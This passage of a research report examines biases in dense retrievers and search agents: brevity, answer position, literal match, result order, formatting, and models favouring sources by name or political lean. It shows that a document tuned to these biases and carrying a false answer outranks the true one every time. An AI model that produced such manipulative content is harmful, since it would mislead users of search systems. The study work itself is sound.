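To measure each bias, they subtracted the retriever's score for the second document from its score for the first on each of 250 questions. They report the t-statistic, the average difference divided by its standard error. Chance alone would rarely produce a value above about 1.97. The dense retrievers they tested had all four biases, and brevity, literal match and position were the strongest.

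Brevity bias probably arises because one embedding has to represent the whole text. As a toy example, suppose an embedding has just two numbers, one for creatine and one for everything else, and the query is (1, 0). A page with a single sentence about creatine has the embedding (1, 0) and scores 1. If its author adds three sentences about football and the model averages over all four, the embedding becomes (0.25, 0.75). The score drops to 0.25, even though the page answers the question just as well.

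Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the biases. In each pair, a short document opened with two mentions of the name in the question and a sentence about it, but lacked the answer. The other document contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Each of the eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in fewer than 10% of pairs, ranging from 0.4% for Contriever to 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a much larger model. Few real pages bury an answer so thoroughly, so these figures describe a worst case, not how often retrievers usually fail. The result still matters for manipulation, because when Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the short document, the retrievers scored it higher every time.

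These biases can look like source preferences because publishers differ in style. A health website that puts the answer in its first line and calls the supplement "creatine" throughout will tend to outscore a journal article that puts its findings at the end and writes "Cr supplementation". Someone comparing the two domains might mistake this for a bias against journals.

Position bias seems to come largely from training data. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, fine-tuned eight different models on questions whose answers lay at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of documents. Each model retrieved best when the answer lay where the answers had been in its training data. They measured sensitivity to position as 1 minus the ratio of the worst score to the best score across positions. For ModernBERT-base, sensitivity was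 0.43 after training on early answers and 0.09 after training on an even mix of positions. Across all models, training on the even mix cut sensitivity by 56–87% without generally lowering average performance.

Off-the-shelf models mostly favour early text, and *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark for position bias, found that the bias grows with document length. One model, NV-Embed-v2, favours late text, so developers can't assume which part of a document a model will favour. BM25 ignores word order, and Yu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which cross-encoders were also robust to position. A good reranker may therefore correct the order of the documents that the dense retriever found, but it can't add documents that the retriever missed.

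### Masking a bias and removing it

Rewriting a question might weaken or strengthen these biases. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) ran the paired-document test on six retrievers with original and rewritten questions. The simplest method asked a language model to rephrase the question, so that "When was X published?" became "What is the publication date of X?". Across the six retrievers and four biases, the average absolute t-statistic fell from 8.72 to 4.02, and the number of statistically significant biases fell from 21 out of 24 to 13.

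A t-statistic depends on how much the score differences vary from pair to pair as well as on their average size, so this drop doesn't show that rephrasing halved the bias. The invented figures below are for 200 pairs.

| | Average advantage of the favoured document | Spread of the differences | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.50 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| Bias masked | 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
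| Bias reduced | 0.25 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

In the middle row, the scores are noisier but the average advantage is unchanged. In the last row, the average advantage is smaller. If the differences follow a bell curve, the favoured document wins about 60% of pairs in both cases, down from 69%, so masking has some use. But the noise also makes better documents win less often.

Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly the retrievers' scores correlated with each surface feature. After simple rephrasing, the correlation with document length fell by 10%, but the correlation with repetition rose by 112%, and the correlation with the answer's position rose by 373% from a low base of 0.11. They conclude that rephrasing mostly masked the biases by adding noise.

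The test with combined biases supports this. On three retrievers, the document with the answer won in 0.0%, 0.8% and 2.0% of pairs with the original questions, and in 0.0%, 0.8% and 3.6% after rephrasing. When several biases favour the same document, its lead is presumably too large for a little noise to overturn.

HyDE did better here, although it had cut the average t-statistic only to 6.95. It asks a language model to write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then searches with that passage. The correlation with document length fell by 56%, probably because the query was now as long as a document. With the most responsive retriever, the document containing the answer ranked higher in 20% of pairs. But the correlation with repetition rose by 59%, because generated passages tend to repeat themselves. They can also be about the wrong subject. For example, when asked where Cesare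 Mori was born, the model wrote about the death of Cesare Borgia.

The best result, 26%, came from a version of HyDE in which the language model had first trained on the article used to make the test pair. A search agent can't do this, because it would have to find the right document before searching for it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that rewriting can reduce biases, such as literal match, that arise when a retriever compares a query with a document, but that biases in the document's own embedding, such as position, probably require changes to the retriever.

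### What commercial engines reward

Nobody outside the companies can run these tests on the rankers behind ChatGPT or Gemini, but outsiders can compare the pages they return. In the repeated searches described in the previous section, Chen and Koudas recorded the order in which OpenAI's search tool listed its results. That order correlated at 0.20 with how closely a page matched the queries in meaning and at 0.08 with its BM25 score. Both figures are low, partly because every page on the list had already passed some test of relevance. They also measured similarity in meaning with a small open embedding model, which may work differently from OpenAI's. Still, much of the order probably depends on signals they couldn't observe.

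Ranking well on Google doesn't seem to help a page rank highly with a retriever. For the same queries, 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's first 50 results, although about half came from websites that appeared there. Links from other websites may help with some engines. Among pages on the same website, Gemini cited those with more links more often, but ChatGPT cited them barely more often.

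Commercial engines also show little sign of favouring early text. On the cited pages, the paragraph that best matched the questions was in the top quarter 32% of the time and in the bottom quarter 28% of the time. The engines may split pages into passages before scoring them, which would remove most of the position bias that researchers find with whole documents.

### Why FAQ blocks seem to work

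Consultants often advise publishers to add features such as an FAQ block, a list of common questions with answers, so that AI systems will cite their pages. To test such advice, Chen and Koudas collected 90 days of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about home internet, which contained 396,188 citations. Across all websites, pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. When they compared only pages of the same website, pages with an FAQ block had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

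This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within each group, here each website. Chen and Koudas found FAQ blocks on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of pages from the least-cited quarter. The example below applies these percentages to two invented websites with 100 pages each.

| | Pages with FAQ | Citations per page with FAQ | Pages without FAQ | Citations per page without FAQ |
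|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular website | 43 | 19 | 57 | 20 |
| Obscure website | 23 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| Both together | 66 | 13.8 | 134 | 11.4 |

On each website, pages with an FAQ block average one fewer citation than pages without one (19 versus 20 on the popular website, 4 versus 5 on the obscure one). But 43 of the 66 pages with FAQ blocks belong to the popular website, compared with 57 of the 134 pages without them. The pooled average is therefore (43 × 19 + 23 × 4) / 66 = 13.8 citations for pages with FAQ blocks and (57 × 20 + 77 × 5) / 134 = 11.4 for the others. FAQ blocks appear to bring 21% more citations only because pages that have them are more likely to be on the popular website.

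To compare pages only with others on the same website, Chen and Koudas subtracted each website's average from the figures for its pages. Across websites, summary boxes, named authors and schema.org markup, which labels a page's content for machines, were associated with 7.5% to 20.9% more citations. None of them had a significant effect within websites.

The features that remained associated with citations measure how well a page matches the questions people ask. Among pages on the same website, those whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question had 15.5% more citations. The corresponding figure for titles was 14.1%, but the title made no difference for ChatGPT. This is consistent with ChatGPT's tendency to rewrite questions, since a title that matches the user's wording may not match the query ChatGPT sends.

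The comparison would miss a benefit to a website as a whole if the site puts an FAQ block on every page, because it has no pages without one to compare. Publishers may also add FAQ blocks to pages that are doing badly, which could hide a real benefit. The result removes the main evidence in favour of FAQ blocks but doesn't prove that they never help.

### How much of the variation retrieval explains

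ChatGPT's search returned an average of 26 pages per question, and the model cited about three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of the list but only 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. By a standard measure of fit, rank alone explained 26.8% of the model's choice among the listed pages. Adding every measured page feature and how well the page matched the queries raised this to only 32.5%. At equal rank, pages with an FAQ block had slightly lower odds of being cited. Part of the advantage of high rank comes from the position itself, and only controlled reordering can isolate that effect.

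This fits the previous section's finding that, among pages of the same website, retrieval explained 32% of the variation and page features explained 2.8%. As a check, Chen and Koudas shuffled the retrieval counts among the pages of each website, and the share explained by retrieval fell to 0.05%. In their smaller market, proposal-writing software, retrieval explained 30% and page features explained 10.0%, but with only 629 pages the difference was not statistically significant.

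Because ChatGPT cites only pages it has retrieved, a count of retrievals is bound to predict citations better than a count of headings. Page features also affect retrieval, so part of the 32% may be due to the page's wording. The comparison shows that most of the explainable difference in citations between two pages of a website arises before the model chooses among its results, but it doesn't show why the search tool returned one page more often than the other.

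The answer can also change within weeks. Chen and Koudas ran their repeated searches after the 90-day collection ended. A page's frequency in the results explained 42% of the variation in citations from the last days of the collection but only 14% from the first two weeks.

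## How much do result order, page format and earlier steps change the choice?

Search agents cite the first result far more often than the fifth. In the sessions that Selvam and Ghosh recorded, the citation rate fell from 85.1% at rank 1 to 66.0%, 54.0%, 49.8% and 42.8% at the next four ranks. But search engines put better pages first, which could produce the whole decline even if order had no effect on the agent.

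An agent can cite higher-ranked pages more often even if rank doesn't affect its choice. Suppose it cites 95% of good pages and 20% of poor ones, whatever their rank. If 80% of pages at rank 1 are good, it will cite 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80% of them. If 30% of pages at rank 5 are good, it will cite 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 42.5% of them. Moving a page from rank 5 to rank 1 would not change its chance of being cited.

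Statistical adjustment can't fully separate the effect of rank from the effect of page quality. Rank still predicted citation after Chen and Koudas controlled for every page feature they measured, but the search engine may rank pages on qualities they couldn't measure. To isolate the effect of rank, a researcher has to move the same page to different positions in the results.

### Replaying a recorded session

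Replay makes this possible. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats a run as a series of steps, each with a state (everything in the agent's context), an action and a result. The run ends with an outcome, such as whether the answer cites a certain page. Since the model's output is partly random, the researcher replays the changed step many times and also reruns it with nothing changed:

effect = average outcome with the change − average outcome with no change

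Rerunning an agent with nothing changed shows how much its choice of sources varies by chance. Suppose an agent cites a page in 12 of 20 unchanged reruns and in 15 of 20 after the page moves up the list. The difference is 15 percentage points, but its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/20 + 0.75 × 0.25/20), or about 15 points, so chance could easily have produced it. About 75 reruns of each version would bring the 95% margin of error down to 15 points.

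In *Bridge Evidence*, the agent keeps searching after the change. Selvam and Ghosh instead regenerated only the final answer, which isolates the choice among documents the agent has already found. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) notes a weakness in the earlier replay studies it reviews, none of which reported how closely a replay with no change matches the original run.

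For *CITECHOICE*, a GPT-5.4 agent answered everyday questions on ten topics, from food safety to personal finance. Each search returned five pages with up to 10,000 characters of text, so the agent didn't have to open any pages. From each of 113 sessions, Selvam and Ghosh took one pair of documents that supported the same fact and made one of them the target. The model then wrote the final answer four times, once for each combination of the target's position (above or below the other document) and format (continuous prose or a structured layout). The model saw no rank numbers or relevance scores, so it could tell a document's rank only from the order of the list.

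### Moving a document up the list

Placing the target above its rival produced a 7.9-point gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 14.9. This was one of 16 secondary comparisons, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the held-out test of 56 new pairs, the average effect was 0.0 points, with an interval from −5.4 to 5.4. Placement may still have a small effect, but neither test supports one close to the 42-point gap between ranks 1 and 5.

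| Places moved | Effect in the main test (pairs) | Effect in the held-out test (pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.3 points (48) | 0.0 points (21) |
| 2 | +13.4 (31) | −6.7 (15) |
| 3 | +13.0 (24) | +9.1 (11) |
| 4 | +30.0 (10) | 0.0 (9) |

Moving a result farther seemed to matter more in the main test, but not in the held-out test. The groups are small and contain different pairs. The main test also used rewritten versions of the target's text, about half as long as the originals, while the held-out test used the originals.

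Order may still matter in particular sessions. One user asked whether an infrequent traveller should use Mobile Passport Control or Global Entry, and the search returned a page about each from the US customs agency's website. In both text versions, the answers cited the Global Entry page once when it was listed first and never when it was listed fifth. They cited the Mobile Passport Control page five to seven times regardless. Both pages come from the same publisher, so a preference for the publisher can't explain the change.

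### Structured text

When the target had headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table, the answer cited it 0.50 more times on average (interval 0.20 to 0.84). This result held after the correction. The total number of citations in the answer did not increase, and the rival lost almost none, so the target's extra citations probably replaced citations to pages other than the rival.

The layout had a less certain effect on whether the answer cited the target at all, estimated at +4.5 points with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. The 113 pairs covered 89 distinct facts. The structured version did better on 18, the prose version on 10, and neither on 61. The test could reliably detect only effects of about 8.5 points or more, so it may have missed a modest benefit.

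It is also unclear whether layout caused the extra citations, because a language model wrote both versions and only 36% of the sentences in the structured version appeared word for word in the prose. Selvam and Ghosh therefore changed only the layout, putting each sentence of the prose version on its own list row. Across all pairs, this raised the chance of a citation by 6.7 percentage points. But on 30 facts for which they generated the answers twice, it lowered the chance by an average of 5.0 points.

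In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) found little benefit from formatting. They gave six models pairs of product reviews with invented brand names, changed one thing between the two reviews, and recorded which one the answer cited first. Organising a dense page into sections made no consistent difference. The date mattered far more, and all six models strongly favoured a review dated 2026 over one dated 2019.

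All these experiments change a page's text after the search tool has retrieved it. A publisher who adds headings to a live page may also change how the search tool ranks it, and retrieval explains much more of the variation in citations than page features do.

### How much of a difference is noise

Selvam and Ghosh regenerated 120 answers from identical transcripts. The yes-or-no outcome changed in 15% of cases, and the exact number of citations to the target changed in 38%.

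To find out how much this noise affects the estimates, they measured the layout effect twice for each of 30 facts. If e₁ and e₂ are the two measurements for one fact, half of the average of (e₁ − e₂)² estimates the variance due to chance. This came to 0.050, out of a total variance of 0.112, so chance accounted for about 45% of the variation in a test with one answer per condition. Generating four answers per condition would cut the chance variance to 0.0125 and the total variance by a third. Unlimited repeats would still leave a variance of 0.062, because the effect itself differs from fact to fact. After a few repeats, adding questions is therefore better than adding more repeats.

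Live searches are noisier, since the queries and results change too. Mehri and colleagues put 100 questions to ChatGPT three times on each of 12 occasions over six days. The cited domains had a Jaccard overlap of 0.304 between runs on the same occasion and 0.279 between runs on different days. Most of the apparent day-to-day change is therefore ordinary variation between runs. A developer who collects one answer a day can't distinguish the two, because a source that is available every day but cited half the time would produce the same record as one that is available on a random half of the days and always cited on those days.

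### Experiments in which order mattered more

Chen and Koudas tested the effect of result order on the models behind two commercial engines, GPT-5.4 nano for ChatGPT and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for Gemini. For each of 100 questions, they showed the model eight real sources in eight rotated orders, so that every source appeared once in every position. Each source was a title and the three paragraphs closest to the question. They did this both with and without rank labels, for 9,600 answers in all.

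GPT-5.4 nano cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, an estimated difference of 17.6 points (interval 15.1 to 20.3). The Gemini model cited sources 57–59% of the time in every position, with a difference of −0.4 points between first and last. Pages that the search engine had ranked highly still got more citations when their position was randomized. So in ChatGPT, the advantage of top-ranked pages comes partly from their position and partly from the pages themselves.

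The result for GPT-5.4 nano may not conflict with *CITECHOICE*. Chen and Koudas compared first place with eighth, while *CITECHOICE* moved documents by only about two places on average. If every place counted equally, Chen and Koudas's 17.6-point difference over seven places would be about 2.5 points per place, or about 5 points for a typical *CITECHOICE* swap. That is less than the 7.9 points in the main test and just within the interval of the held-out test.

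The model probably matters too. Chen and Koudas gave two models the same sources in the same orders, and position affected only one of them. Selvam and Ghosh used the full GPT-5.4, and nobody has run the same test on both it and the nano version. The *CITECHOICE* documents also appeared in long conversations, often with results from several searches, which may have made the order within one list less important.

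Vishwakarma and colleagues found the strongest effect. In all six models, the odds that the first-listed review would also be the first cited were above 1,700 to one. But the two reviews were nearly identical, which left little besides order to affect the choice, and 86% of the answers in the whole study contained exactly one link. In *CITECHOICE*, the typical answer had 29 citations spread over six documents, so a document could lose the top position and still be cited.

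Result order may affect which sources a model cites without affecting how accurate its answers are. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) found that models answered just as accurately when retrieved passages came in random order as when a more sophisticated method arranged them. One reason is that retrievers often rank misleading passages highly, so putting the top-ranked passages where the model uses them best also promotes the misleading ones.

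### When the agent has to decide what to open

In the experiments described so far, the model received the text of every document. Many agents first see short excerpts and must choose what to open, so order can also affect the answer by influencing which documents they open. Xiao and Yu (2026) studied this in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, using 10 models and 1,000 synthetic worlds. Each world consists of 19 to 29 very short documents about invented people and events, so the models can't answer from memory.

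In one question, Xiao and Yu asked the agent who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two name Maren Morrow. The first results page always lists one document naming Ashdown, one naming Morrow and one irrelevant document, each with a nine-word excerpt. The agent could make only three tool calls, and each search or opened document counted as one. Xiao and Yu swapped the positions of the Ashdown and Morrow documents and counted how often the agent gave the wrong answer.

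Xiao and Yu found that putting the wrong document first increased wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 points in nine of ten models. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a firm result. When the researchers instead supplied all five relevant documents in full, order made almost no difference in any model except Qwen3-Next, where the difference was 7.5 points.

This comparison changes more than whether the model has to search. A model that receives all five documents sees three that support the correct answer and two that oppose it. An agent that uses its three calls for one search and two documents may see only one on each side, in which case order can have more influence on its answer. The outcome also differs from that in *CITECHOICE*, where both documents supported the same fact and either could be cited without making the answer wrong.

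The records of opened documents suggest that result order affects models differently. In 142 of 200 runs with the wrong document listed first, Claude Opus 5 did not open the correct document on the same results page, and it gave the wrong answer in 43% of those runs. In the 58 runs where it opened a document supporting the correct answer, it never gave the wrong one. MiniMax M2.5 opened such a document in 181 runs but still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. Making Opus open more documents might therefore help, while MiniMax would need to get better at weighing the documents it opens.

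Order probably matters less when the excerpts are longer. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six agents excerpts of up to 512 tokens, and the agents typically opened only one to three pages per question. Pagadala and colleagues found that an agent often didn't open a page containing the answer, even when they put it at rank 1 of the agent's first search.

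### Failing to retrieve, open or use counter-evidence

An agent may also start with a wrong idea. In another set of worlds, Xiao and Yu added a sentence to the user's question that suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. They labelled every document in advance, so when the agent answered wrongly, they could tell whether it had never retrieved a document supporting the correct answer, had retrieved one but not opened it, or had opened one and still given the wrong answer.

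The table shows how each rate changed when the user suggested a wrong answer. "Counter-evidence" means documents that support the correct answer.

| Model | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened it, given retrieved | Gave the wrong answer, given opened | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% → 21% | 99% → 100% | 19% → 12% | 43.5 points |
| Qwen3-Next | 76% → 66% | 77% → 39% | 2% → 6% | 34.0 |
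| GLM-5 | 76% → 75% | 100% → 98% | 1% → 25% | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 76% → 75% | 99% → 90% | 23% → 45% | 21.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77% → 79% | 99% → 97% | 0% → 0% | none detected |

Luna went wrong in its queries. The share that named the wrong candidate rose from 14% to 79%, and the keyword search returned documents about that candidate. ChatGPT similarly adds familiar brands to its searches, but here the name came from the user. Qwen3-Next mostly retrieved the counter-evidence but opened it less often, while GLM-5 opened it almost every time but then set it aside more often. The rates for opening and setting aside the evidence cover only the runs that reached each stage, so they show where runs failed but don't measure each stage's separate effect.

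Xiao and Yu then instructed the agents to search for evidence against their own leading hypothesis. Luna's accuracy rose by 30.0 points as it retrieved more counter-evidence, and Qwen3-Next's rose by 23.0 as it opened more. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points although it opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often. MiniMax opened it 7.0 points more often, yet its accuracy fell by 10.5. A developer who counted only opened documents would have misjudged the instruction's effect on both GLM-5 and MiniMax.

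The same division appears with longer, real documents. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested six agents on 830 difficult questions and sorted the errors by whether the agent had ever retrieved a document sufficient for the answer. Five agents made 52–64% of their errors without ever retrieving such a document. The sixth, Kimi K2.6, made most of its errors after retrieving one, although it and DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the other five, were almost equally accurate.

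Pagadala and colleagues isolated the last stage, in which the model answers from its sources, by switching off search and supplying passages that contained the answer. When the conversation included a confident wrong answer from the model itself, the accuracy of Nemotron, an open-weight model from Nvidia, fell by 16.1 points. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 12.6. But gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it repeated the error, so a source can lose influence even when the model doesn't accept the claim that contradicts it.

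### Work the agent has already done

Failed searches can also keep an agent away from useful sources. Xiao and Yu asked an agent which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. One trail of documents led to the answer, and another, through the organising committee, did not. They began some runs with a record of ten searches along the useless trail, and others with a record of about the same length containing ten irrelevant searches. They checked whether any later search returned mostly documents from the useful trail.

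Qwen3-Next found the useful trail in every run without a history, in 87% of runs after the irrelevant searches, and in 23.5% after the dead end. Having a long history therefore accounted for 13 points of the drop, and its contents for the other 63.5. The dead end reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven other models and had no effect on MiniMax. The test excluded Fable 5 because its safety filter blocks invented tool histories. Describing the searches as a previous assistant's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference.

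A developer can test for this kind of effect by restoring the session just after the failed searches, replacing those searches with irrelevant ones of similar length, and letting the agent continue. Deleting the failed searches would also shorten the history, and that alone made a difference for Qwen3-Next.

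## Do models favour some sources when the content is equally good?

An agent usually sees a publisher's name or web address next to the text, and the name may influence its choice. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports relabelling tests on twelve language models from six providers, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4.

### The same text under different names

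The tests covered news, research papers and online shopping. In the news test, Khan and colleagues gave a model two stories with the same meaning, each labelled with a different outlet, and asked it to pick the one with the higher journalistic standards. They calculated how often the model picked each outlet across all pairings. A model that judged only the text would pick each outlet in about 50% of its pairings.

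Most of the models clearly favoured some sources. Preferences were stronger in larger models and weak in the smallest Llama and Qwen models. They were also stronger among news outlets than among journals or shops. Models with strong preferences mostly ranked the sources in a similar order, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same web text. The order changes with the subject, and when a model is asked directly which sources it prefers, its answer may not match the choices it makes.

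If two stories differ only in the source's name, a model that must choose the one with higher standards can base its choice only on the name. The test therefore shows how the model ranks sources, but not how much the name affects its choice when the texts also differ.

Models generally ranked an outlet about the same whether it was identified by its name, web address or social media handle, with some exceptions. For example, GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its full name, but in only 53% of those that used its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% of those that used the address of its X account. The model apparently didn't associate the handle with the organisation.

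### News outlets and political bias

Preferences for outlets can look like political bias. Khan and colleagues used 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. For each event, they asked the models to choose one of three articles, one from each kind of outlet. They did this with the outlets' names hidden, shown and swapped between articles.

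Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, while smaller ones chose more evenly. When the names were swapped, the models still largely chose by name, so a right-leaning article did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found a similar effect on citations. They gave five models 1,340 questions about events from 2024, each with one article from the left and one from the right, and counted which articles the answers cited:

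index = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100

The index ranged from 5.0 for Qwen2.5-7B to 10.6 for Qwen2.5-14B. An index of 10.6 means left-leaning articles received 55.3% of the citations. The larger model had the stronger lean in both model families where Dai and colleagues tested two sizes. Differences in relevance probably don't explain the lean, because human annotators judged the two articles equally relevant for 47 of 50 sampled questions.

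To separate the effect of the names from that of the text, the researchers tested one version with the names removed and another with the names swapped. Suppose the text adds *c* points to the index and the names add *s*. The index should then be *c* + *s* with the original names, *c* with no names and *c* − *s* with swapped names. If *c* is 1 and *s* is 7, for example, the three values are 8, 1 and −6. The results roughly fitted this pattern. Removing the names greatly reduced the lean, though a slight lean to the left remained, and swapping them moved the index about as far again in the same direction.

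The names had little effect on ordinary retrievers. Across six of them, the index ranged from −2.8 to 1.6 with names shown, and removing the names changed it by about one point at most. This suggests that the preference arises when the language model chooses what to cite.

A researcher who counts how often a model picks left-leaning articles may be measuring its preference for certain outlets rather than for their political views. The model may favour those outlets because they are better known or have better reputations for accuracy. Readers see more of the left-leaning outlets either way. To find out why the model picks them, researchers would have to compare outlets that have similar reputations but different politics.

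### Matched comparisons in live searches

In the experiments above, the researchers chose the documents, but Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, let twelve agents search for themselves. The agents handled 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for academic papers. A search tool returned up to ten results per query, each with a title, an excerpt and a web address. The agents couldn't open any pages, but they could search again or select any number of results to show the user.

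Different sources offer different items, so Song and colleagues first had to establish which items were equally good. They divided each request into requirements, such as "machine washable" or "under $50", and used a language model to label which requirements each result met. They gave the model only the result's title and excerpt, without the source's name or address. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 85–89% of the requirements, about as often as the annotators' labels matched each other.

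They then paired results that appeared in the same list, came from different sources and met exactly the same requirements. To remove the effect of position, they showed the agent every rotation of the list and compared the two results in each pair when they were in the same position. For example, they checked whether the agent selected the Walmart result when it was third, and whether it selected the eBay result when that was third. GPT-5.4-nano's shopping requests alone yielded 9,857 pairs and 86,362 comparisons.

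### From comparisons to a preference score

A source's average result in these comparisons would be misleading, because sources face different rivals. A hotel site that mostly appears beside Facebook posts will average better results than an equally popular one that mostly appears beside Booking.com. Song and colleagues therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method of rating competitors from pairwise contests. It estimates all the ratings together, so beating a strong rival counts for more than beating a weak one.

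Each comparison has three possible outcomes. The agent selects only the item from source *i*, only the item from source *j*, or both or neither, which counts as a tie. If β is a source's rating and ν sets how common ties are, the probabilities of these outcomes are proportional to

- exp(βᵢ) for only *i*
- exp(βⱼ) for only *j*
- ν × exp((βᵢ + βⱼ) / 2) for a tie

Song and colleagues shifted the ratings so that they average zero. A source's preference score is its chance of winning against an average source minus its chance of losing:

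score = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν × exp(β/2))

Take a source with a rating of 0.4, and set ν to 1.

| Outcome | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only this source's item selected | exp(0.4) = 1.492 | 40.2% |
| Only the average source's item selected | exp(0) = 1 | 26.9% |
| Both or neither selected | 1 × exp(0.2) = 1.221 | 32.9% |

The score is 0.492 / 3.713 = 0.132, so the agent should select this source's items about 13 percentage points more often than equally suitable items from an average source. If ν were 4, ties would make up 66% of comparisons and the same rating would give a score of 6.7 points. Song and colleagues estimated ν separately for each agent and type of request, so scores are easier to compare between agents than ratings are.

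Comparisons from the same request are not independent, because they come from the same lists and runs. To allow for this, Song and colleagues resampled whole requests 10,000 times and refitted the model each time. They called a source "preferred" if its rating was significantly above zero and "dispreferred" if significantly below. They called all other sources "neutral", meaning only that the evidence was too weak to show a preference.

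### Which sources agents favoured

Every agent favoured some sources and disfavoured others for each of the three types of request. The table shows the range of scores across the twelve agents for some of the most common sources.

| Source | Type of request | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Shopping | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Shopping | −6 | +27 |
| Target | Shopping | 0 | +12 |
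| Booking.com | Accommodation | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Accommodation | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Accommodation | −52 | −19 |
| arXiv | Academic papers | +16 | +34 |
| Medium | Academic papers | −26 | −5 |

Agents split on only two of the twelve most common sources, Amazon and eBay, which GPT-5.4-nano avoided and several other agents preferred. For the other ten, no agent preferred a source that another avoided. The average rating is zero by definition, so some sources had to score above zero and others below it, but chance would not produce this much agreement between agents.

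The agents also treated similar businesses differently. All twelve preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half of the agents avoided Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences.

A single rating only roughly summarises how an agent treats a source. Song and colleagues found correlations of 0.54 to 0.76 between the actual results for each pair of sources and the results implied by the ratings. An agent's treatment of a source therefore also depends on other things, such as the particular items or the competing sources.

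### When a worse item wins

Song and colleagues next looked at pairs in which one item met exactly one more requirement than the other. Suppose a user wants a hotel with a pool and free parking. A Booking.com result mentions only the pool, and a Facebook result mentions both. If the agent selects the Booking.com result and leaves out the Facebook one, they call this an inversion. The table gives the median inversion rate across agents and types of request.

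| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Worse item won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

If sources made no difference, the first and last rates would be similar. In the first row, the rate ranged from 48% to 97%, although the 97% figure comes from only 39 comparisons.

Being dispreferred usually affected a source's chance of selection more than being preferred did. In shopping, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna chose a worse item from a neutral source over a better one from a dispreferred source in 78% of cases. It chose a worse item from a preferred source over a better one from a neutral source in 30% of cases.

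The 68% covers only comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two items, so the share of all comparisons is lower. The judge also made mistakes, and some of the "better" items were probably no better, which may partly explain why the worse item won 19% of the time even between neutral sources. The source labels and the inversion rates also come from the same runs, so an item that an agent happened to favour would improve its source's label and win these comparisons, which could exaggerate the gap. But such effects are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 68% to 2%.

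### Hiding the source

Two items that meet the same requirements can still differ in other ways, such as clarity or detail, and the agent may prefer one for that reason. The matched comparisons alone therefore can't show that the source's name affects the choice.

To test this, Song and colleagues replayed the same searches with eleven of the agents. They first removed the web addresses and replaced source names in the text with "the website", then restored the addresses, and finally the names. Restoring both raised the average score of preferred sources by 5.8 points and lowered that of dispreferred sources by 5.9. Among the most common sources, the median scores in the matched comparisons were +15 for preferred sources and −18 for dispreferred ones. The two sets of sources differ, but names and addresses seem to account for less than half of the preference, and the rest seems to come from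 the text.

However, hiding the name may not hide the source completely. One of the altered listings still contained the phrases "New with tags", "1 available" and "Item number", which are typical of eBay. An agent could still identify the source from this format, so the test may underestimate the source's influence.

In nine of the eleven agents, restoring the addresses produced more than 80% of the total change. Agents may still use names in the text, but the word "Walmart" adds little once the address shows "walmart.com". If Song and colleagues had restored the names first, the names might have produced most of the change. The full addresses can also contain words that describe the item, so their effect may not come entirely from the source.

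### Changing the source

A relabelling test avoids these problems by attributing the same text to each source in turn. Song and colleagues took matched pairs of items, one from a preferred source and one from a dispreferred source. They removed all source names from the text and gave each item a bare address such as "https://walmart.com/". The agent saw each pair with the original addresses and with the addresses swapped, in both orders each time, and had to choose one item.

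An agent that always chose the better text, or always chose the first item, would choose each address twice, and so would choose the preferred source 50% of the time. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to the preferred source's address minus the percentage that went to the other address.

| Type of request | Lowest of 12 agents | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
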